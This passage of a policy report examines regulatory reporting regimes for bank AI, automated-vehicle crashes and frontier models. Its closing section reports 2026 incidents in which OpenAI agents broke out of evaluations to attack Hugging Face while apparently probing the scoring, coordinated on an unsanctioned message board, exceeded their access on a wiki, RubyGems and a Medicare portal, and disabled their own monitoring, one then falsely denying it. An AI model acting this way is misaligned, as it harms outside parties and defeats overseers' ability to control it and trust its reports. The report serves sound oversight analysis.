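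SS1/23 has no such exclusion. It applies regardless of technology, and a model's inputs and outputs may be qualitative, so a language model that summarises loan applications could count. The bank still has to decide whether its chatbot is a "quantitative method". Minor changes in April 2026, listed in the PRA's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026), did not affect this. Firms seem content with the British approach. They said at meetings described in the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) that principles gave them enough room to innovate.

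In November 2026 the OCC partly filled the American gap with a framework for its examiners. The OCC (2026) uses the administration's term "Super Intelligence" for AI and suggests judging a system's risk by the consequences of a failure and the authority the bank has given it. By that test, a simple program that can make payments may be riskier than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework creates no enforceable requirements, though a complete inventory may support good governance under it. Examiners may therefore ask for an inventory that the bank was not required to make.

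By June 2026 regulators had begun to ask banks about AI in routine examinations, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions that examiners may use and documents they may request. Federal regulators were asking whether banks used Chinese technology, had AI agents in their cyber defences and could control increasingly autonomous systems, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

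These conversations are more promising than a form because an examiner can follow up on a vague answer. But the regulators haven't published what banks told them. The incidents that Anand and colleagues mention as background came to light in other ways. For example, the security company CrowdStrike disclosed that someone had probably used AI agents to hack South Korean banks.

### What the British surveys found

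The most informative public figures come from surveys that the Bank of England and the FCA run every two years. These surveys describe the industry as a whole and don't create a register of each firm's systems.

The share of firms using AI rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). The Bank published its fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on October 26, 2026. It put adoption at 86%, according to Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026).

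Most firms now use AI agents too, but they limit their autonomy. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times article on the survey, reports that 80% had deployed agents and only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year.

The figures on suppliers are more worrying. In 2024, a third of all AI uses came from outside suppliers. In 2026, 53% of the systems that firms considered most important did (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). The two percentages don't measure a trend, because the first covers every use and the second only the most important systems.

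Supply is also concentrated. In CMS's *BoE/FCA*, the 2024 shares of the three most common suppliers are 73% for cloud computing, 44% for models and 33% for data. In 2026 three suppliers accounted for 79% of firms' reported relationships for cloud and computing power. Because the 79% is a share of relationships rather than firms, it doesn't show how many firms would be in trouble if one supplier failed. A contract for storing old emails could also count as much as one that runs a bank's payments.

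Only 24% of firms in the 2026 survey said they had a deep understanding of the outside systems they used, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own assurances about security. When a regulator asks such a firm whether its AI is secure, the firm may just repeat the supplier's sales claims. Even a firm that reports honestly and on time may do this, because it doesn't know the answer itself.

The survey is limited because only about 100 firms completed all of it, and they reported on themselves. Even if the Bank had picked 100 firms at random, a result of 86% would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Firms with well-organised AI teams may also be more likely to finish a long questionnaire. The survey runs every two years, which is slow for a technology that changes in months. Firms could have deployed agents widely and come to depend on a new supplier between the 2024 and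 2026 editions without either change appearing in the figures.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across the major economies, found similar weaknesses internationally. In its October 2025 report on monitoring AI adoption, it concluded that most authorities were at an early stage. They relied largely on surveys and conversations with firms, used different definitions of AI, and struggled to judge how critical a given AI service was. The board was reviewing monitoring methods, not looking for faulty systems. It proposed indicators that authorities could use, especially for dependence on suppliers. Differing definitions make that dependence harder to measure. If one country counts a fraud filter as AI and another doesn't, adding up their figures won't show how many banks use the same filter.

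### Finding a dependency that no single firm can see

A regulator that combines many firms' reports can learn something that no firm knows, even if every firm understands its own contracts perfectly.

In a hypothetical case, 30 banks buy fraud-detection software from ten small vendors, each of which sells to three banks. Every bank thinks its risk is modest because only two competitors use the same product. But eight of the ten vendors run their software on the same AI model. If the developer of that model has an outage, 24 banks lose their fraud detection on the same day.

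No single company could have worked out that 24 of the 30 banks depend on the same model. A bank knows its own vendor and perhaps the vendor's supplier, but not what the other 29 banks have bought. Each vendor knows its own three customers, and the model's developer knows the eight vendors but may not know which banks they serve. A regulator that holds all 30 lists can find the overlap by grouping the entries by underlying supplier.

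The count depends on banks reporting their vendors' suppliers as well as the vendors, and identifying each company in the same way. If some banks enter a supplier's brand, others its Irish subsidiary and others nothing, regulators will see several small groups of banks instead of 24 that depend on the same supplier.

### Europe's register of technology contracts

The European Union has collected this kind of information since 2025 under its Digital Operational Resilience Act. Financial firms must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and submit it to their regulator, which passes it on to the EU's three financial supervisory authorities. For services that support critical functions, the register must also list the important subcontractors. Most of the contracts are for things like data centres, software and network connections, so it isn't an AI register.

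About 1,000 firms took part in a voluntary trial the authorities held in 2024. Only 6.5% of the registers passed all 116 data quality checks.

The failures were less serious than they sound. Half of the registers that failed did so on fewer than five checks, and a trial is meant to find such errors before the real deadline. Still, a single error can spoil the analysis, depending on where it is. A supervisor can still count a firm among a supplier's customers if the firm gets a contract's start date wrong, but may miss the firm if it leaves out the supplier's identification code. The automated checks also can't find a contract that a firm forgot to enter.

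The trial's strength was that it included checks on the files. SEBI's form relies heavily on free text, and the Department of Veterans Affairs could leave a whole column blank in the US federal inventory. A system that checks each file on arrival can return it for correction while the person who filled it in still remembers the contract.

In November 2025 the European authorities used the registers to designate 19 technology suppliers as critical. The list included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, along with data providers, consultancies and telecoms companies. European supervisors can now demand information from these companies directly, inspect them and make recommendations.

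People in finance knew before the designation that banks depend on Amazon and Microsoft, but the registers showed how many firms depended on each supplier, for which functions, and how easily they could switch. The authorities could use that evidence to justify supervising companies that aren't financial firms. Of the reports in this section, these led most directly to a new use of regulatory power.

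Britain has a similar power over critical suppliers, but Parliament's Treasury Committee complained in January 2026 that the government had not yet designated any. The Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA replied that April, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). The Bank's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* cites its regular survey and a group of public and private experts studying the risk of relying on a few model providers. The survey can show that the risk exists, but supervisors need supplier contracts to know which banks a particular failure would hit.

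None of the 19 suppliers on the European list is mainly a developer of AI models. That may be because few banks ran critical functions on such models in early 2025, or because banks can buy AI through another supplier. A bank that uses OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud has a contract with Microsoft, so OpenAI appears in the register only if the bank lists it as a subcontractor.

The European register identifies suppliers but has no separate category for AI. In India, brokers report each AI system and whether an outside company built it, but the form has no field for that company's name. To count the firms that depend on one AI model, a regulator would need each entry to show that the system uses AI and to name its supplier and model.

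## What did compulsory crash reports for automated vehicles reveal?

Financial firms mostly report which AI they use, but companies that make or run automated vehicles in the United States also have to report crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, has required this since June 2021 under Standing General Order 2021-01. The reports have started or supported several investigations, some of which led to recalls, though in the best-known case the company left the most important fact out of its report.

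### Which crashes companies must report

The order covers two kinds of technology. Level 2 driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot or Ford's BlueCruise, can steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver must keep paying attention. An automated driving system, such as the one in Waymo's driverless taxis, does all the driving, at least in some circumstances.

The duty applies only to companies that NHTSA has named and served with the order, not to drivers. There were 108 such companies in 2021, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021), and 106 in May 2026.

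The current rules are in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect that June. A crash on a public road counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. A company therefore can't exclude a crash because the system handed control back to the driver a second before impact. The deadline depends on the damage and the type of system:

| Most serious result of the crash | Driver assistance | Automated driving |
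|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable person | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | No report | 5 days |
| Property damage above $1,000 | No report | 15th of the next month |
| Property damage of $1,000 or less | No report | 15th of the next month, if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved |

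The five days start when the company receives "notice" of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't verified the facts. A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost the company up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series. Fifty reports, each 100 days late, would reach the maximum.

### Why Tesla reports the most crashes

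The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but can't regulate carmakers. It counted the crash reports involving driver-assistance systems that companies filed between July 2021 and December 2025. Tesla filed 2,439 of them, about 85%, and Ford filed 35.

These figures don't show that Tesla's system is 70 times as dangerous as Ford's. The number of reports depends on three things:

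reports = miles driven with the system on × crashes per mile × share of crashes the company learns about

Dividing by miles would turn the count into a rate, but the rate could still mislead. Take two invented carmakers:

| | Maker A | Maker B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven with the system on | 1,000 million | 100 million |
| Reportable crashes | 1,000 | 200 |
| Share the maker learns about | 90% | 10% |
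| Reports filed | 900 | 20 |
| Reported crashes per million miles | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Actual crashes per million miles | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Maker B's system crashes twice as often per mile, but its reported rate is less than a quarter of Maker A's.

Carmakers differ in how much they learn about crashes. Tesla's cars send data to the company over the mobile network, and Tesla listed this data as the source for 83% of its reports. Ford also collected data from its cars, but the data didn't show whether an airbag had deployed. Ford listed vehicle data as the source for only two of the 35 crashes. The NTSB's percentages imply that leaving out every report that came from vehicle data would lower Tesla's share of the reports from 85% to about 56%.

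Tesla also doesn't learn of every crash involving its cars. When NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation in 2024, it noted that Tesla received data mostly on crashes in which an airbag or similar device had fired. Only about 18% of the crashes that US police record involve an airbag deployment. The NTSB concluded that the federal database probably doesn't reflect the full extent of driver-assistance crashes.

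The order also gives carmakers a reason not to improve their crash detection, because one that detects more crashes has to file more reports and looks worse than one that collects little data. The consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) proposed requiring any manufacturer with the technology to detect crashes to find and report them. The NTSB (2026) recommended that NHTSA require new cars with driver assistance to alert their makers to reportable crashes. The NTSB's proposal seems better because it would also cover carmakers that don't have the technology yet.

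### Investigations that the reports started or helped

NHTSA's staff read the reports and look for patterns. If they suspect a defect, they open a preliminary evaluation and demand more information from the manufacturer. They may then upgrade the case to an engineering analysis. If a defect poses an unreasonable safety risk, the manufacturer must recall the vehicles, and NHTSA can order a recall if it refuses. The remedy for a software defect is often an update that the car downloads.

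The clearest case involves Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which is a Level 2 system despite its name. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation after identifying four reports under the order of crashes in sun glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. Together, the reports suggested that the system might not cope when its cameras couldn't see well. Police at any one crash might reasonably have blamed bad weather and an inattentive driver. In 2026 the agency upgraded the investigation to examine whether the system detects poor visibility and warns the driver in time (NHTSA, 2026). By then it was citing crashes from media reports as well as those reported under the order.

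The reports played a smaller part in the Autopilot investigation. NHTSA opened it in August 2021, about six weeks after issuing the order, because of 11 crashes at emergency scenes going back to January 2018. Most of those crashes happened before the reporting duty existed. The agency also used its power to demand data directly. *Tesla Receives Special Order From NHTSA Concerning Autopilot Probe* (Dnistran, 2023) reports that Tesla faced fines of up to $26,315 a day if it did not answer on time.

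Crash reports were more useful for checking the repair in Tesla's December 2023 recall than for finding the fault. Tesla recalled about two million vehicles for a software update. According to Teslarati, a news site about Tesla, the update added more prominent alerts and could suspend a driver who repeatedly failed to pay attention. In April 2024 NHTSA closed the investigation and opened another into whether the recall had worked. The next month it told Tesla that the company had reported 20 more crashes involving cars with the updated software.

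Reports also contributed to a recall of driverless taxis. In May 2024 NHTSA began investigating 22 incidents involving Waymo vehicles, including collisions with gates and chains. Waymo had reported some of the incidents under the order, and the agency had found others in public sources. In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 vehicles, which it had already updated.

In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating whether Full Self-Driving breaks traffic laws. It again drew on several sources: six crash reports about cars that had entered an intersection on a red light, plus 18 complaints and a news report about similar behaviour. NHTSA then asked for vehicle data and video on individual incidents. Tesla (2026) got an extension to March 9 to prepare the files.

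### Investigations that began elsewhere

A vehicle that breaks the law without hitting anything doesn't trigger a report under the order. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after the media reported that a Waymo taxi had driven around a stopped school bus in Atlanta, without crashing. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles two months later.

The same gap appears in a newer case involving Tesla's driverless taxis. According to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), a petitioner sent the agency three links to video of the taxis allegedly speeding near schools. NHTSA opened a review in October 2026 to decide whether to investigate. It also used public information to open an audit of the Cybercab, a Tesla taxi with no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) says the audit will examine how Tesla certified that the vehicle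 met federal safety standards.

Some commenters asked NHTSA to require reports of near misses. The agency refused in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), its notice about renewing the order, because the extra reports would burden companies further. The refusal is understandable, since a robotaxi may brake hard many times a day for harmless reasons. But companies could manage a narrower duty to report traffic offences near schools.

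### What Cruise left out

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then started to pull the car over while she was still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

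Cruise sent NHTSA its first report the next day, as the order then required for serious crashes. The report described the collision but not the dragging. Cruise left the dragging out of its ten-day follow-up too.

Cruise employees also met regulators on October 3. According to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, the employees meant to play the full video rather than describe what it showed. Connection problems probably kept some regulators from seeing all of it, and the employees didn't mention the dragging, though more than 100 people at Cruise already knew about it.

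California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on October 13. Cruise insisted it had shown the department the whole video at the first meeting. On October 24 the department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless vehicles. In November Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles to stop them from pulling over after a crash like this one.

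The financial penalties came later and were modest:

| Authority | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million, plus extra reporting and a plan to improve compliance |
| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement |

Quinn Emanuel had found no proof that employees intended to deceive regulators, and blamed poor leadership and mistakes of judgment. But Cruise admitted in its agreement with the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. The suspension probably hurt the company more than the fines. Cruise never resumed its driverless taxi service, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024, citing cost and competition.

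Police and firefighters were at the scene that night, and regulators had access to other people who knew what had happened, so the crash report didn't uncover the crash or the dragging. The duty mattered because it made Cruise put its account in writing. The company couldn't dispute what its report had left out, though it could dispute what a regulator had seen over a bad video connection.

### Tesla's late reports

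In August 2025 NHTSA (2025) announced that Tesla had filed many reports several months or more after the crashes. Most had been due within one or five days of the company receiving notice of the crash. Tesla submitted many of the late reports in a single batch and others gradually. It blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

NHTSA opened an audit to establish the cause and extent of the delays in Tesla's crash reports and what the company had done about them, according to *US probing delays in Tesla crash reports involving driver assistance systems* (Shepardson, 2025). As with the blank answers from Veterans Affairs, the evidence was in the filings, where anyone could see the delays by comparing crash dates with filing dates. This comparison only works for crashes that Tesla eventually reported.

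Whether Tesla broke the rule may depend on when it received notice. Suppose a car sent crash data to Tesla's servers in March, but a software fault hid the data from employees until July. The order defines notice as information received from any internal or external source "in any form", which suggests the report was due in March. Tesla has a better defence if the fault kept the data from reaching it at all.

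The audit has produced no published conclusion or penalty. The latest known document is NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla dated October 10, 2025.

### What outside researchers can't read

NHTSA publishes the reports every month, but companies may ask it to keep three fields confidential: the system's version, whether the car was operating in the conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Companies have to justify each request and mark the specific words in the account they want withheld.

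Without these three fields, a researcher may know the date of a crash, the car's speed and the injuries, but not which software was running, whether it was meant for that road or how the crash happened. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, had to work from redacted federal records. They could identify the three crashes but apparently not which of the two Tesla systems each car was using.

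In 2024 The Wall Street Journal filled some of the gaps by matching Tesla's federal reports with police reports it had collected from individual states. It reconstructed 222 of more than 1,000 crashes, and in 44 of those a Tesla on Autopilot had veered suddenly. The matching took a great deal of work, although NHTSA already had the missing accounts.

Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details may be trade secrets, but argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential. NHTSA replied that the law prevents it from releasing confidential business information, even to state governments, but promised to keep reviewing what companies had withheld. A description of two cars colliding seems unlikely to qualify as confidential very often.

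### What the industry objected to

Carmakers have complained about the order since it began, and a 2023 amendment made some of the changes they wanted, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023). In December 2024 Reuters reported that Donald Trump's transition team had recommended abolishing the reporting requirement. Reuters' sources said Tesla disliked the requirement because the company thought NHTSA presented the data in a way that misled consumers about the safety of Tesla's cars.

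NHTSA kept the order but eased it in 2025. It extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five, stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash, and no longer required reports of many crashes with minor damage. It also ended the requirement to report a driver-assistance crash just because a vehicle needed towing.

The agency expects companies to spend a total of 19,208 hours a year on the reports, down from an earlier estimate of 31,319. That averages about 180 hours for each of the 106 companies, or roughly a month's work for one person. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, and the Texas transport department questioned the estimates. Even double the current estimate would be a small burden for a company that sells cars with these systems, though it might be noticeable for a start-up.

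NHTSA also stopped requiring companies to file a monthly report when they had no crashes. This saves paperwork, but a missing report no longer shows that a company has broken the rule, as it does under India's requirement for nil declarations.

The amendment didn't fix the problem of misleading comparisons, because companies still don't have to report mileage. NHTSA says the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to allow "apples-to-apples" comparisons between systems. NHTSA can request mileage during an investigation, which is enough for its own work, but Tesla is right to complain that the public list makes it look far worse than other companies.

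### Why a crash is hard to hide

Some commenters wanted every report independently verified. NHTSA refused because this would delay the reports and add to their cost. It compares the reports with police reports, news coverage and complaints from drivers. Few authorities that keep AI registers have similar sources to check against, and a frontier-model developer may be the only one to see a failure inside its systems.

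Ford learned from outside sources about two fatal crashes involving its BlueCruise system in early 2024. It found out about the first, in San Antonio, nearly two weeks later from a post on an online forum. After the second, in Philadelphia, a state police officer asked the NTSB whether it had experience with BlueCruise. The NTSB contacted Ford, which had been unaware of the crash for a month. Ford then reported both crashes to NHTSA, which opened an investigation that April and upgraded it in January 2025, according to Carrier Management (2026).

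The police knew that cars had hit stationary vehicles and that three people had died, but they could not have confirmed that BlueCruise was on without Ford's help in reading the cars' data. So although a witness can reveal that a company failed to report a crash, investigators may still need the company's help to find out what the software did.

NHTSA can require a company to hand over logs and video, fine it for refusing, and order a recall after finding a safety defect. A few similar crashes in different states can therefore lead to a change in the software of every car that uses it.

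## What have reporting duties for frontier models caught so far?

Reporting duties for frontier models have led to at least one confirmed incident report, in which OpenAI told the European Commission's AI Office that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. There may be other reports, because California keeps the ones it receives confidential. Most of what the public knows about OpenAI's other incidents in 2026 came from researchers, journalists and the company's own voluntary disclosures. Reporting duties matter more for frontier models than for cars, because a car crash usually leaves wreckage and witnesses, while the developer may be the only one who can see what a frontier model did during an internal test.

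### The federal duty that ended in 2025

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 created the first American reporting duty for frontier models. The order required the Commerce Department to collect the reports under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government demand information from industry. The duty applied to companies developing, or planning to develop, models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

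These companies had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights and how they protected both from theft. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do something dangerous, such as help with a biological weapon. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the Act to compel developers to report information, especially safety test results. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security ran a pilot survey that year. In September it proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, and estimated that no more than 15 companies were above the thresholds. It never finalised the rule. President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025.

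The government is not known to have published any of the filings, the number of companies that filed or anything it learned from them. The Defense Production Act protects such information, so the lack of publication doesn't show that companies ignored the duty. Few if any models had passed the threshold before the repeal, and the early reports were probably mostly about plans.

The order covered training, security and test results, but did not separately require incident reports. If it had still been in force in 2026, the government might have known more about what OpenAI's models could do, but would not necessarily have learned that the models had attacked another company.

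### What California requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does require incident reports. The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

| What happened | What else must be true |
|---|---|
| Someone accessed, changed or stole a frontier model's weights without permission | It led to death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk caused harm | The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion in damage |
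| The developer lost control of a model | It caused death or bodily injury |
| A model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring | It happened outside a test designed to provoke it, and showed materially increased catastrophic risk |

These conditions exclude a lot. If a foreign government stole a model's weights and nobody got hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first category. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators narrowed the bill in response to opposition by limiting some categories to incidents that cause harm. They also dropped the independent audit requirement and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

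A developer has 15 days after it "discovers" an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), or 24 hours if the danger is imminent. The law doesn't define discovery. Carmakers' deadlines start when they receive notice of a crash from any source, but an AI developer could argue that it discovered an incident only once its staff understood what the logs meant.

The largest developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. These summaries could give the state some warning about unreleased models, although they cover the developers' assessments rather than everything that goes wrong.

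Members of the public can report incidents too, so a company attacked by an AI agent could file its own report. Cal OES must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review reports from the public.

All of these reports are exempt from California's public records law. Starting January 1, 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual summary of anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. Its web page for submitting reports, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, doesn't give the number of filings, and no other official count is known. Until the summary appears, the public can't tell from the lack of a public report whether a developer filed one.

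The summary may not settle much either, because a count of zero would be as ambiguous as the state's empty return on high-risk systems.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, the RAISE Act and SB 315. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that both define a critical safety incident exactly as California does. An incident outside California's definition is therefore outside theirs. New York's law has a stricter reporting deadline of 72 hours, but it takes effect in January 2027, so it didn't apply to the incidents of 2026.

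The identical definitions make compliance easier for developers. They also mean that the second and third states will add little if the definition is too narrow.

### What the EU requires

As of July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted incident-reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The EU's reporting deadlines of 15, ten and two days apply to high-risk systems. The AI Act has separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with "systemic risk".

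Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the test for systemic risk, or after learning that it will. The Act presumes that a model meets the test if its training compute is above a threshold. The Commission does not appear to have published how many notifications it has received.

The developer must also report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's summary, notes that the Commission has published a template for these reports. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

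- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025. The code turns "undue delay" into deadlines of two to 15 days, including five for a serious cybersecurity breach. It also covers near misses, a category that the Act lacks. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, notes that a near miss can oblige a developer to reassess its safety framework or update its report on a model. But the developer doesn't have to file a separate incident report, so the AI Office may not hear about the near miss promptly.

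The reporting duty has applied since August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce it until August 2, 2026. It can now investigate, demand corrective measures and, in serious cases, have a model restricted or withdrawn, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Next Web reported that the unit with these powers had 36 people.

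### Four incidents at OpenAI

Four OpenAI incidents from the spring and summer of 2026 show how the duties work in practice. All of them happened before the Commission's new powers took effect.

| Incident | Month | How it came to light | Report to an authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents took over a German wiki | May | A news report in September | Accounts conflict |
| Agents used the software registry RubyGems | May | Outside researchers in September | No formal report to the EU's AI Office |
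| An agent breached a Medicare portal in Australia | June | The Australian government learned of it in September | No compulsory report is known |
| Agents broke into Hugging Face | July | OpenAI announced it on July 21 | OpenAI reported it to the EU's AI Office |

Whether OpenAI reported any of the four to California is not public.

### Hugging Face

The Hugging Face intrusion, the most serious known case, took place during a cybersecurity evaluation that OpenAI was running on its own models. METR, an independent evaluation group, investigated and found in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

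OpenAI announced the incident publicly and also told the AI Office. The report counts as a catch only if it came before the announcement. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes a Commission official as saying on July 31 that both companies had informed the Commission before the incidents became public. The source is an anonymous repost of a news story, so the quotation is weak evidence. In Anthropic's separate incident, its model Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

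If the official was right, the Commission learned of the Hugging Face attack from OpenAI, so the reporting duty caught the incident. The benefit was probably modest, because OpenAI was about to publish the news anyway. The Commission gained a few days at most, plus any details the announcement left out. The duty may also have made OpenAI more willing to announce the incident at all, but nobody outside the company can tell.

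Lawyers disagree about how far the reporting laws cover attacks like this one. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act, but that future incidents may not have to be reported. LawAI finds it "far from clear" that the attack was reportable under the American state laws.

It's unclear whether California's law required OpenAI to report the attack, because it may not fit any of the law's four categories. The attack isn't known to have injured anyone or caused close to $1 billion in damage, which leaves only deception of the developer. That category excludes tests designed to elicit deception, but the exclusion may not apply because OpenAI designed the evaluation to test hacking. Even so, breaking out of a test environment isn't necessarily deception, and someone would also have to show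 that the agents' conduct materially increased catastrophic risk. The law's definition of that risk mentions autonomous cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, which strengthens the argument for reporting.

A less famous incident fits the fourth category better. In October OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) reported that the agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring, and that one had then falsely denied doing so.

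That is close to a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, and it didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI said the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, but it had no satisfying explanation. If the company accepted the benign interpretation, it could conclude that catastrophic risk hadn't materially increased and that it had nothing to report. This is another case of self-classification, and it is harder to check than most because the developer holds nearly all the evidence about why its agents behaved as they did.

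### The German wiki

In May, thousands of OpenAI agents posted about 18,000 messages on a wiki used by German software developers, apparently to gather tips about the program they were running under. They had permission to read the site but not to change it. A news report made the episode public on September 4. Hennis, who writes for a company that sells compliance training, cites Reuters as reporting that OpenAI's leadership had known about it for weeks.

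OpenAI then confirmed the incident and promised a framework for disclosing such events. The EU code has deadlines, but not for this kind of event (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*).

It isn't clear whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident to the AI Office. On September 7, when reporters asked about the wiki, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident* (2026) and EFE's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) both included his statement in their coverage of the wiki, and Hennis took this to mean that OpenAI had reported the wiki incident. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on September 18, says OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack, not the wiki incident.

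Euractiv's account seems more likely, because it covers each incident separately and Regnier may have been referring to the earlier report. The Commission could clear this up by publishing the date and subject of each report it receives, which would reveal very little about the developer's technology.

OpenAI may not have broken the law even if it didn't report the wiki incident. Nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed, and Hennis found it hard to fit the event into the Act's definition. He also points out that the code lists public forums among the places a developer may monitor to see how people use its models. A developer monitoring such forums could have noticed thousands of its own agents on one of them.

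### RubyGems

RubyGems is a public registry where programmers download software. Ruby Central, which runs it, suspended new registrations for four days from May 12 and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). Ruby Central had therefore noticed an attack at once, but the public learned of OpenAI's part in it only four months later, when outside security researchers published their findings, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* (2026).

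OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems but said they did so for harmless tasks and to collect public information. It could not confirm the researchers' allegation that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

This is the clearest case of an incident that didn't lead to a report. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about RubyGems and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal incident report. Euractiv's headline calls this a failure to follow EU rules, but the article is less definite, because the Act doesn't make clear how severe an incident has to be before a company must report it. OpenAI can reasonably argue that it had nothing to report if its description is accurate. That argument is much weaker if the researchers are right, though they would still have to connect the attack to one of the four outcomes in the definition.

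Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty narrowly, since the only incident it is clearly known to have reported is also the worst. That is plausible, but a developer that read the definition correctly would also report only the worst incidents if the definition itself was too narrow. The AI Office could help by publishing its own view of which of these incidents counted as serious.

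### The Medicare portal

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government wasn't told until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

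None of the AI reporting laws clearly covered the breach. Its known effects were too small to meet California's definition of a reportable incident. The EU's AI Office deals with risks in the European Union, and the portal was in Australia. Australia's privacy law requires an organisation to report a serious breach of personal data that it holds, but that puts the duty on the victim, here the government, which could report the breach only if it knew about it.

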